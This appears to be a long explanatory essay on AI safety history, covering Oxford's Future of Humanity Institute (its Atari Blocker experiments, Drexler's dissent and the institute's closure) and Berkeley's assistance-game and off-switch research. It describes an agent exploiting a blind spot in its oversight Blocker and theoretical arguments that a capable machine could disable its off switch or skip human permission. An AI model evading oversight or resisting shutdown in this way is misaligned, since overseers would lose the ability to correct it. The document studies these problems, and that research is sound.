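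A person watched the program play a video game and replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one before it took effect. The program also received a penalty for each blocked action. A second program, the Blocker, then learned to copy the person's decisions and took over from them. The researchers tried this on three Atari games, with about four and a half hours of human oversight, and chose one catastrophe for each game: moving the paddle too near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and dying on the first level in Road Runner.

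The method prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the programs still learned to play well. Without oversight, they caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but never reached zero.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. The program could score more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the easy first level. The Blocker prevented this at first, but after 16 million frames the program learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, apparently because the Blocker had not learned to recognise danger there. Deaths rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training data, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

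Heavy penalties without blocking did not work either. In Pong, a program that had learned to avoid catastrophes gradually lost this training and had to cause more of them to relearn it, so a Blocker has to stay in place permanently.

The greatest obstacle was human labour. In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, saw one attempted catastrophe in every 166 observations, and had to label 120 of them, which comes to about four and a half hours. Training a Blocker takes longer when the program is already safer, because the person must watch more observations to see each attempt. Once the Pong program had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers estimated at least a year.

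### Drexler's dissent

Eric Drexler, a nanotechnology pioneer who joined FHI in 2011, questioned the picture of AI behind most of this work. According to Sandberg, Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many tasks have little need for an agent with its own goals, and that companies were more likely to build many AI services for different purposes. Together, these services could provide the benefits of superintelligence without some of the risks of a single goal-driven machine.

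Drexler's argument is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only about what is possible. But if he is right, much of the research on shutdown buttons is about a kind of machine that nobody needs to build.

Sandberg thinks the book anticipated many later developments in language models. This is true of chatbots that answer one request at a time, but less so of recent models, which companies train to work as agents on long tasks. Even if such agents are unnecessary, companies have found them useful enough to build.

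### Surveys, misuse and governance

After its informal poll in 2011, FHI helped make systematic surveys of AI researchers a common method. Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran one, and Katja Grace and colleagues ran another in 2017. The researchers in Grace's survey expected human-level AI within a few decades and saw a real chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Respondents to follow-up surveys in 2022 and 2023 expected human-level AI sooner.

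Sandberg acknowledges that the experts agree on little and that there is good reason to doubt their forecasts. Knowing how to build current AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting future ones. The surveys are more useful for tracking how opinion in the field changes, which requires asking similar questions repeatedly.

FHI also studied how people might use AI to do harm. Its 2017 workshop on this led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on forecasting, preventing and mitigating such misuse. Co-author Shahar Avin worked at CSER. Alignment would not solve this problem, since an AI that does exactly what its user wants is also more useful to a criminal.

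A technical solution would not help if developers chose not to use it. Allan Dafoe came to FHI in 2017 to start a programme on AI governance, meaning how governments, companies and other institutions should manage the technology. He published its research agenda the next year. The programme became FHI's largest team before leaving the university in 2021.

Its researchers used history, law and policy analysis more than computer science, so a philosophy faculty could house their work without buying special equipment. Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report on Chinese AI capabilities challenged several common misconceptions about China's competition with the United States. Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe looked for lessons in the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause" to spread the benefits of advanced AI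 widely instead of leaving them to private companies.

### What later research took up

The Future of Humanity Institute's list of its key papers includes *The Superintelligent Will*, *Safely Interruptible Agents* and *Racing to the Precipice*. It omits *Corrigibility* and *Trial without Error*, although researchers have recently returned to both.

*Corrigibility* has been more useful for stating the problem than for solving it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still refers to the conditions set in 2015 and reports little progress since in defining goals that are both useful and corrigible. It illustrates the problem with a more familiar example, in which a company trains a chatbot to win users' approval, finds after release that it flatters them, and needs to correct it.

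Human intervention has become a practical technique in robotics. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) cites *Trial without Error*. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a program that decides when to interrupt a robot, what the robot should do instead and when to return control, with a person as backup. The Oxford Blocker served a similar purpose, but the newer program keeps learning alongside the robot. Most other systems of this type still need a person to monitor the robot, so the labour problem that Saunders and colleagues measured remains. These methods also have sources outside Oxford, including DAgger, a technique in which an expert specifies what to do in the situations a learner reaches.

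Saunders and colleagues aimed to complete training without a single catastrophe, whereas the roboticists behind the newer systems use intervention mainly to make robots learn faster from less data.

Utility indifference has proved harder to apply because it requires a utility function that people can read and edit, and today's large language models don't contain one. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, so engineers have no obvious place to add Armstrong's correction.

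## Why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute

In 2020, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring staff and raising money. The institute shrank for more than three years, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Oxford has never publicly explained the freeze. Nearly all the evidence comes from people who worked at FHI, and they disagree about how much the institute was to blame.

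### An institute larger than its faculty

At its largest, just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff by Sandberg's estimate, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors. Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that it had outgrown the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty prized well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI prized "cool ideas that could improve the world".

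Several former staff said that relations got worse after Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018. Timpson declined to comment. FHI also won its largest grant that year and started a two-year programme for young researchers, which gave the faculty's administrators many more posts and contracts to handle. Relations may have worsened because the new chair was stricter, because the office was overloaded, or for both reasons.

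A participant told Ough that in 2019 FHI's staff listed threats to the institute's existence in a shared document and voted on them. The document seems to have remained private. Many people suggested some kind of administrative trouble, and some named a hiring freeze. Somebody also suggested that too much of FHI's research stayed in private documents.

### Why FHI could not spend its own money

FHI was legally part of Oxford, which employed its staff and accepted its grants. Donors who gave to FHI were in practice giving to the university for FHI's use. The faculty ran FHI's accounts and controlled much of its hiring.

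To hire a researcher, FHI needed the faculty to allow the post and an appointment panel to approve the candidate. Panel members from outside the institute had to be able to understand the candidate's work. Sandberg recalls that FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. It also struggled to hire anyone without a conventional academic career, and he says this sometimes kept out people from under-represented groups. Salaries had to fit Oxford's pay scale.

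Dismissing staff was so hard that FHI offered only short contracts, usually for two or three years, and extended about 30 per cent of them. This let FHI take chances on unusual people, but also meant that most staff could stay only if the faculty agreed to a new contract.

After a funder approved a grant and the university accepted it, the money still had to reach a faculty account that FHI could spend from. For one small grant, this last step took Carrick Flynn, an FHI administrator, 308 emails. FHI staff jokingly made this a unit of measurement, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. At five minutes an email, one Oxford is almost 26 hours.

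Flynn insists that the number of emails is real. It is good evidence that a routine step could take an absurd amount of work, but it doesn't show who was at fault. Some of the emails may have been requests for information that FHI had failed to supply. Neither Flynn nor Sandberg gives the size of the grant or says how typical it was.

Other funding never reached FHI. Early in the pandemic, FHI researchers ran a forecasting website that reached 10,000 users a day. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, wanted to produce longer-range global forecasts that could warn of a second wave. A donor offered to pay, but part of the money would have gone to software engineers outside the university. Ough reports that accepting the grant proved too difficult, so the expansion never happened. CHAI avoided this kind of problem by getting its engineers through the non-profit BERI.

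Money for salaries is especially likely to go unspent, because nobody can be paid until a post has been approved and a contract signed. As a result, FHI had millions of pounds from Open Philanthropy and too few people to spend it on.

### The freeze and the departures

The freeze began in late 2020 and covered new staff, new research scholars and fundraising, though the faculty sometimes relaxed it after negotiation. Every former FHI member Ough interviewed believed the restrictions were meant to throttle the institute. Their agreement is strong evidence that relations had broken down badly, but they were not present when the faculty decided, and its motives may have been different.

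The hiring freeze did FHI far more harm than it would at first have done to a department whose professors had permanent posts, because FHI relied on short contracts. Suppose 40 people have three-year contracts that end at evenly spaced dates. About 13 contracts run out each year, and if the institute extends 30 per cent of them, nine people leave who would normally be replaced. Sandberg admits in *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024) that the short contracts "really bit us once we could not hire". By June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size.

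FHI also tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy. Staff told Ough that this was not well received.

The governance group left in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. GovAI's announcement, *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, gives a more specific reason. The group's director, Allan Dafoe, had the chance of a senior job at DeepMind. Oxford said he could not hold both that job and his Oxford post, and that the group's status as an Oxford centre depended on him having a post there.

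The two explanations are compatible. GovAI had already considered setting up a non-profit, partly because it would have much less administration, and most of its members worked at other institutions. The announcement is probably the more tactful version, since several of the people involved still worked at FHI and needed the university's approval to take part. Sandberg wrote after the closure, when he had less reason to be careful.

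Ben Garfinkel, who took over as acting director of GovAI, reported that leaving Oxford had given the group more freedom in hiring and fundraising, and that it had raised $3.8m for the coming years. FHI was under a fundraising freeze at the time. But the two groups were not fully separate when GovAI relaunched. They were in the same building, and Garfinkel still headed FHI's own AI governance team.

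In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who had designed and led the programme for young researchers, resigned. In his letter to Bostrom, which he also shared with staff and some of FHI's allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but described him as a poor delegator who put little effort into communicating with staff. He thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had harmed the institute.

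The letter eventually reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt had not sent it there. Bostrom told Ough that it was well meant but "set us back administratively by about a year". The letter is some of the best evidence about FHI's management because Cotton-Barratt wrote it to help the institute improve, long before anyone had a reason to assign blame for the closure.

The remaining administrators worked very long hours. Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations roles, sometimes worked 22 hours in a day. When she left in June 2022, the faculty sent a part-time administrator to cover a fraction of her work. FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year.

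### FTX and the 1996 email

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism and had been planning large donations to protect humanity's long-term future. FHI shared a building with effective altruist charities at the time, and some of its staff had travelled back and forth to Bankman-Fried's base in the Bahamas that summer. The collapse hurt FHI's reputation by association. The loss of possible donations probably mattered less, since FHI already had money it could not spend.

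Two months later Bostrom had a scandal of his own. Émile Torres, a former supporter of work on the long-term future who had become a critic, found an email that Bostrom had sent to an internet mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. In it Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. Bostrom heard that somebody was searching the archive and published the email himself on 9 January 2023, in *Apology for an Old Email*.

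In his later apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting, rejected it completely and said he had first apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He also wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care sometimes led to differences in cognitive capacity, and that he would leave others to debate whether genes played any part. Some of FHI's staff disapproved of the apology, and one former colleague called it insensitive.

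Oxford condemned the views in the email, suspended Bostrom and investigated. It barred him from contacting his colleagues or doing any work for FHI. When his staff asked what would happen to the institute, the university said that this was a matter for the director. In August the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and that it accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to work.

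The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, an online discussion of the closure, a participant who had been consulted before the scandal in a review of FHI's position at Oxford described the relationship as "already highly dysfunctional". Bostrom says the university told him, when he asked, that the email had not influenced the decision to close FHI, and Oxford has not contradicted him. The affair may still have hastened the closure. It left FHI without its director for months when it badly needed somebody to negotiate, and it probably made the institute harder to defend.

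### The rescue plans

FHI's senior staff considered several solutions. Bostrom could have continued to direct the research while a chief executive ran the institute, which would have dealt with Cotton-Barratt's main complaint. FHI could also have joined one of Oxford's colleges, which govern themselves, or left the university as the governance group had done. But the staff were reluctant to give up their connection with Oxford.

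They also discussed moving FHI to the physics department, which would have kept it inside the university under different administrators. The plan fell through, and Ough found that staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging it, though he reports no evidence beyond the suspicion. A physics department would also have had its own reasons to hesitate over an institute of philosophers and policy researchers whose director had just been under investigation.

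In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker came to his desk and asked for his computer back. Bostrom, who was abroad writing a book, later said that the closure was a relief and that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

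### The dispute over blame

Sandberg described FHI's final years as a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Bostrom described "a pressure to conform" and "death by bureaucracy" in a statement quoted by the Oxford Times. He told Ough that the faculty was used to hiring somebody to teach ancient philosophy and then hiring a replacement 40 years later. FHI needed to change direction every few years, work with companies and recruit quickly. Bostrom believed that by 2019 or 2020, new rules and procedures were there "to throw sand into the gears".

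The strongest point in favour of this account is that FHI still had money and ideas. It had a large grant, and it had warned of the dangers of pandemics before one arrived. An institute in that position would normally grow, but FHI shrank because the faculty would not let it hire.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped run FHI from 2011 to 2015 before leading CSER at Cambridge, remembers that when he arrived, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head of administration as a petty tyrant who blocked everything they wanted to do. He began meeting the administrator monthly to go through FHI's plans and found that nearly all of them were possible, although FHI sometimes had to follow a procedure it had been ignoring or tell somebody who needed to know. Skipping these steps had created a great deal of extra work for the administrator. He later worked overtime to help FHI meet deadlines, and worked on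 Easter Monday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport.

Ó hÉigeartaigh admires Bostrom for protecting FHI's intellectual independence and does not think its research should have been more conventional. He thinks the same stubbornness led to both the independence and the quarrels. But he objects that Bostrom also fought over things that had nothing to do with research, even fonts and expensive cups. Each fight used up goodwill that FHI would need later. In a comment quoted by Ough, he wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative".

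Other evidence supports him. The faculty reprimanded FHI's staff for using Gmail instead of the university's email system and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a visitor and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. These offences were trivial, but an administrator who dealt with them every week might well have lost patience. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that Bostrom's stubbornness was good in a philosopher but not in the head of an institute with difficult politics to manage. A former colleague disputed that Bostrom was a rule-breaker and called him "an extreme stickler for rules".

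Flynn puts more of the blame on the university. "FHI died because Oxford killed it", he wrote after the closure. But he praised Ó hÉigeartaigh for helping to keep the institute alive and said people should take his criticism seriously. Flynn had to manage relations with the faculty too, and compared it to being caught between a belt grinder and a bigger belt grinder. This suggests the friction came from both sides.

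Ó hÉigeartaigh and Flynn may disagree partly because they knew FHI at different times. Ó hÉigeartaigh's monthly meetings worked when the institute was small and one helpful administrator could solve most problems. Flynn was there later, when it was much larger and each side had more to resent. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that his approach would have worked so well by the end.

Sandberg concedes much of the case against FHI. He writes that it put too little effort into university politics and made several serious mistakes in communicating with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people would take its messages. He also thinks it "somewhat failed" to replace its informal habits with a proper structure as it grew. These admissions are more credible because Sandberg spent 18 years at FHI, regretted its closure and otherwise blames the faculty.

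In *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef in which odd fish can live in the gaps, and FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole". This is probably the fairest short explanation. The rules were slow from the beginning, and FHI lived with them for 15 years. The Global Priorities Institute, a smaller and more conventional group in the same faculty, outlasted it. But FHI came to create more work for the faculty while the goodwill needed to get it done was running out. Toby Ord, who gave a eulogy for FHI at an Oxford pub, called its closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than one sufficient cause.

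### Oxford's side

The university has said little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the student newspaper that the closure was a "difficult decision" and thanked FHI's researchers for an important contribution, according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* (2024). When Ough sent the university detailed questions, it replied that it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Neither statement mentions a fault on FHI's part or gives a reason for the freeze. Daily Nous' *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024) noted that the faculty's reasons for the freeze were not public.

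Bostrom reports that the university told him privately it was closing FHI because it did not have the operational capacity to manage it. That fits the evidence about paperwork, but only Bostrom has reported it. It also doesn't explain why the faculty could not have used some of FHI's funding to hire more administrators.

Even the case against FHI comes almost entirely from its former staff. Nobody from the faculty has publicly described what it was like to deal with the institute, how many hours it took up or what FHI would have had to do to end the freeze. The faculty's minutes and the review from before the email scandal might settle much of the argument. There is good evidence that the relationship failed and that both sides contributed, but without those documents there is not enough to say how much each was to blame.

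### What remains at Oxford

Within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the Faculty of Philosophy. Oxford said the lab would do "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing, with entirely new staff, and give more attention to classical philosophy. Ough assumes the lab was meant to replace FHI, but Oxford has not confirmed this. Still, the lab's existence suggests that the faculty did not object to studying the future of AI as such.

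Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School to work on AI governance. By 2025 he had also joined Forethought, a non-profit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI. Forethought is based in Oxford but independent of the university, and it also employs Fin Moorhouse, who worked with Ord at FHI. Most of the work closest to FHI's has therefore moved outside the university, though some of the researchers have stayed in the city.

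Sandberg kept his home in Oxford but moved his research to the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, which he hopes will become something like FHI for northern Europe. Bostrom, who told Ough "I feel I've had my fill of academia", left the university and became principal researcher at his own Macrostrategy Research Initiative.

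## Berkeley's research on machines that are uncertain about human goals

Stuart Russell proposed giving a machine a single aim, to satisfy human preferences, without telling it what those preferences are. The machine would have to learn about them from what people do. If someone reached for the off switch, the machine would have evidence that it had misunderstood, and so a reason to let them press it. Armstrong and his colleagues at FHI, by contrast, started with a machine that had a fixed goal and looked for a way to make it accept shutdown.

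Russell's group turned this proposal into mathematics in a series of papers starting in 2016. The central theorem is simple. The main critics accept it but doubt that a real machine or person would meet its assumptions.

### Learning goals from behaviour

An ordinary reinforcement-learning program starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Inverse reinforcement learning, a field that Russell helped to start in 1998, instead takes a record of somebody's behaviour and looks for the reward function that the behaviour would maximise.

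Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out two problems with using inverse reinforcement learning to align a machine. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning might conclude that coffee is valuable and want some for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the permanent aim of earning reward for the person. The second, harder problem is that the method assumes people act as efficiently as they can, as though nobody were watching. But someone teaching a robot to make coffee would slow down, explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and let it try, even if its first cups were bad.

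The Berkeley researchers therefore described a game with two players, a human and a robot:

1. Chance picks a starting situation and a reward function. Only the human sees the reward function, but the robot knows how likely each possible one is.
2. On every turn both players see the situation, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, which depends on the human's reward function.

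Because the players share the reward, the human has a reason to teach and the robot to learn. Researchers now usually call this kind of model an assistance game. Alan Fern and colleagues published a similar model in 2014, but they treated the human as part of the robot's surroundings, not as a player who might choose to teach.

One of the paper's examples shows why teaching differs from ordinary expert behaviour. A human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one item of each kind is worth 1, so an expert working alone would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50.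 By making one of each, the human therefore loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's items.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task, using 500 random reward functions. The expert demonstration went straight to the best place on the map and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. The teaching demonstration also visited other good places, and the robot's estimates were better on every measure. A program played the human in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show that real people teach this way.

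The robot also has to guess whether the person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares two ways of guessing wrong. A robot can take a demonstration literally when the person meant it as a lesson, or treat it as a lesson when the person was just doing the task. The paper proves that the person and robot do better together when the robot makes the first mistake, which suggests that a designer who is unsure should choose the more literal robot.

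### Treating a reward function as evidence

Engineers often write a reward function instead of demonstrating a task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) extended the group's approach to this case, arguing that a robot should treat the reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt and never thinks about lava. If the robot later meets lava and follows her reward function literally, it may drive into it.

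The robot can instead infer which true goals would have made Alice's reward function a sensible choice for the maps she had in mind. The researchers assume that she is more likely to choose a reward function that produces good behaviour on those maps. Since the maps contain no lava, a goal that heavily penalises lava fits her choice as well as one that ignores it. The robot cannot determine how bad lava is, so it picks the route with the best worst-case result across the plausible goals.

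In simulations, robots that reasoned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the reward function literally. They also handled a version of the boat-race problem, in which two sensors agreed during training but not afterwards, by going to a target that both sensors recognised. Both kinds of robot did worse when a separate program classified the terrain first. The literal robots did worse because the program sometimes misclassified lava as the target, while for the others the classification made it harder to work out which goals were plausible and how uncertain to be about them.

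A robot that plans for the worst avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted. They suggested that the robot should ask its designer about such cases.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduced the shutdown problem to a single decision. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, and the robot knows only how likely each value is. It has three options:

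- It can act without permission, which is worth E[U], the average of U weighted by the robot's probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. A rational human allows it if U is positive and switches the robot off otherwise, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever value U takes, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. Averaging preserves this, so E[max(U, 0)] is never below max(E[U], 0), and waiting is never worse than the other options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

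Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot defers, the human allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, even though it is fairly confident that the action is good.

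The robot benefits from letting a human switch it off because the human knows things about human goals that the robot doesn't. If lightning sometimes switched the robot off at random, the robot would have good reason to install a lightning rod.

People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e, or 8 − 12e. This equals the value of acting, 4, when e is 1/3. Above that error rate the robot does better by ignoring the human. The limit depends heavily on how confident the robot already is:

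| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

A robot that is completely certain about human goals will defer only to somebody who never errs. This is sometimes right, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch. But a robot can also be certain and wrong, and by the same calculation it still won't defer to a person who sometimes errs.

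A robot with no idea what people want is useless, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. "The Off-Switch Game" found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### When every possible goal is wrong

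Carey's criticism, published a year later, concerns a robot that is uncertain in the recommended way but has a bug. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54.

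A robot with the bug takes the risky action whatever the human says, because even the lower figure is better than 1. In 5 per cent of all cases the result is −50, which reduces the average by 2.5. Nothing in the game is worth more than 2, so the average result is negative however well the human plays. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it, since shutdown is worth only 0. Because of the bug, every goal the robot considers is wrong, and no evidence from the human can correct that.

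Programming the robot to automatically obey the switch raises the average to 0.9. The human asks for the safe action and shuts the robot down if it disobeys. But this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which the switch works.

Smitha Milli and colleagues at Berkeley had proposed a partial safeguard, in which a robot simply obeys at first and then checks how well its model predicts the orders it received. Carey replied that a system protected against some kinds of error would still resist correction of the others. He thought it safer to depend on one small piece of software that engineers could check thoroughly than on all of a machine's beliefs about human goals.

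### A machine that no longer needs to ask

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out an objection from MIRI researchers that applies even without a bug. The off-switch game gives the robot only three options, but a capable machine could also prevent its shutdown, study people until it had learned everything it could about their goals, and then act.

In the example above, a machine that could find out whether U was +10 or −20 before acting would expect to earn 8. That is as much as it would get by deferring to a perfect human and more than it would get by deferring to a fallible one, so it would have no reason to wait for permission. The problem begins before the machine has finished learning, because a machine that expects to learn later has a reason to protect itself now.

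This would be harmless if the machine learned what people really wanted, because it would then do only that. The danger is that its method of learning leads it to the wrong answer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that explains the argument, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is uncertain only about the colour. Its makers see the mistake and try to shut it down. The AI needs them only to find out which colour they like, and it can do that by asking. Once it knows the answer is red, it has no reason to defer to them.

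The off-switch paper had already listed this weakness as an important limitation. The human's decision was the robot's only source of information about its goal, and the paper noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide.

Russell replied to the blog post. He thought its claim that nobody knows how to build a machine that plays assistance games was true only of deep learning. Future systems might combine neural networks with parts that engineers can program directly, as game-playing programs already do. He also rejected the complaint that learning human values merely replaces the problem of writing down the values with the problem of writing down a rule for learning them. He pointed out that nobody can work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head, but writing a correct algorithm for it is real progress. Russell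 maintained that a machine that started with weak assumptions and revised them gradually would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, conceded that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he argued that if the rule is perfect, nobody will need to switch the machine off, and if it isn't, the machine will resist being switched off.

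Yudkowsky is right about the off switch, at least for a machine that can learn without people's permission and stop them from interfering. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer to a person only while that person knows something the machine cannot find out more easily without them. The theorem still applies to machines that depend on people to correct them, which is the case Russell's model describes best. Yudkowsky's argument therefore matters most for the very capable machines that worried both men.

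### People who don't act on their preferences

A machine that learns from behaviour needs some theory of how people make mistakes. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to lose or just played badly, and the moves alone don't show which. A post on Astral Codex Ten gives a more ordinary example. Its author had rewritten the post several times, frowning and sometimes cursing at the keyboard, and a naive program might conclude that he enjoyed this.

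The early Berkeley papers use very simple models of people. The human in the off-switch game makes random mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. The paper on reward functions also leaves out systematic errors, such as always forgetting the same kind of hazard, though the researchers planned to add them. Both papers assume a single human, so they don't deal with people who want different things.

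*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human as sending an imperfect signal about a preference, which the robot then interprets. It proves that a robot will never disable its off switch if the human is fully rational. If the human is less rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. This supports Russell's advice to build uncertainty into machines, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to interpret people correctly.

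### What the human cannot see

CHAI's own researchers found another gap in the theorem. The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot does, an assumption least likely to hold for a very capable machine. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when each side can see something that the other can't.

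In their main example, a person asks an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, but the AI doesn't. The AI obtains a piece of code and can tell which version it suits, but the person can't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

| Operating system | Code written for 1.0 | Code written for 2.0 |
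|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks permission. A person running version 1.0 should refuse, since the possible results are +3 and −5, and a person running version 2.0 should agree. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The AI can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 by running code for version 1.0 immediately, where the worst result is −1, and asking only about code for version 2.0. The best policy therefore bypasses the human half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and both sides want the same thing.

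The person benefits on average, so the AI isn't harming anyone here. But people could no longer assume that a well-meaning AI would always let them check its plans, and they might struggle to tell a well-meaning AI that avoided checks from one that did so for worse reasons.

Garber and colleagues proved that the obvious remedies can make the AI defer less often. These include giving the human more information, giving the AI less, and letting the two exchange a limited amount. Deferring never hurts the AI's performance if it can tell the human everything it has observed. In the file example, it would only have to say which kind of code it had. The person would then run the code only when the versions matched, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Telling the human everything would be harder for an AI that had read a million documents.

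Like the original, this model also assumes that asking for human attention loses no value. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed in 2022 that the original result depends on this assumption. In the earlier example with values of +10 and −20, deferring to a perfect human is worth 4 more than acting, so the robot would stop asking if each question reduced the value by more than 4.

### An assistant that builds houses

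For years, researchers tested assistance games only on tiny problems, usually with ten or fewer possible goals. Larger problems seemed too hard to solve because the assistant must track every goal the person might have and plan for all of them at once. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Russell and Dragan, applied the approach to a problem with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

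The researchers used a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it block by block, in a space 11 blocks long, 10 wide and 10 high. The assistant can place and break blocks too, but never sees the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct action by either of them and lose a point for each wrong one.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed because most of the assistant's guesses were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated guessing the goal from deciding what to do. Their program predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and uses these predictions to search possible sequences of actions. The search method comes from AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go and chess.

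The assistant also needed a simulated person to practise with. The researchers recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared several models of their behaviour. Models based on near-perfect rationality predicted people's actions badly and produced the worst assistants. Models that both imitated the recordings and planned ahead produced the best ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that the theoretical worry about human irrationality matters in practice, though imitating builders is much easier than modelling how people choose careers or vote.

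In simulation, the person needed an average of 245 actions to build the house alone and 179 with the new assistant, which built about 26 per cent of it. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert built only about 3 per cent and saved the person about four actions.

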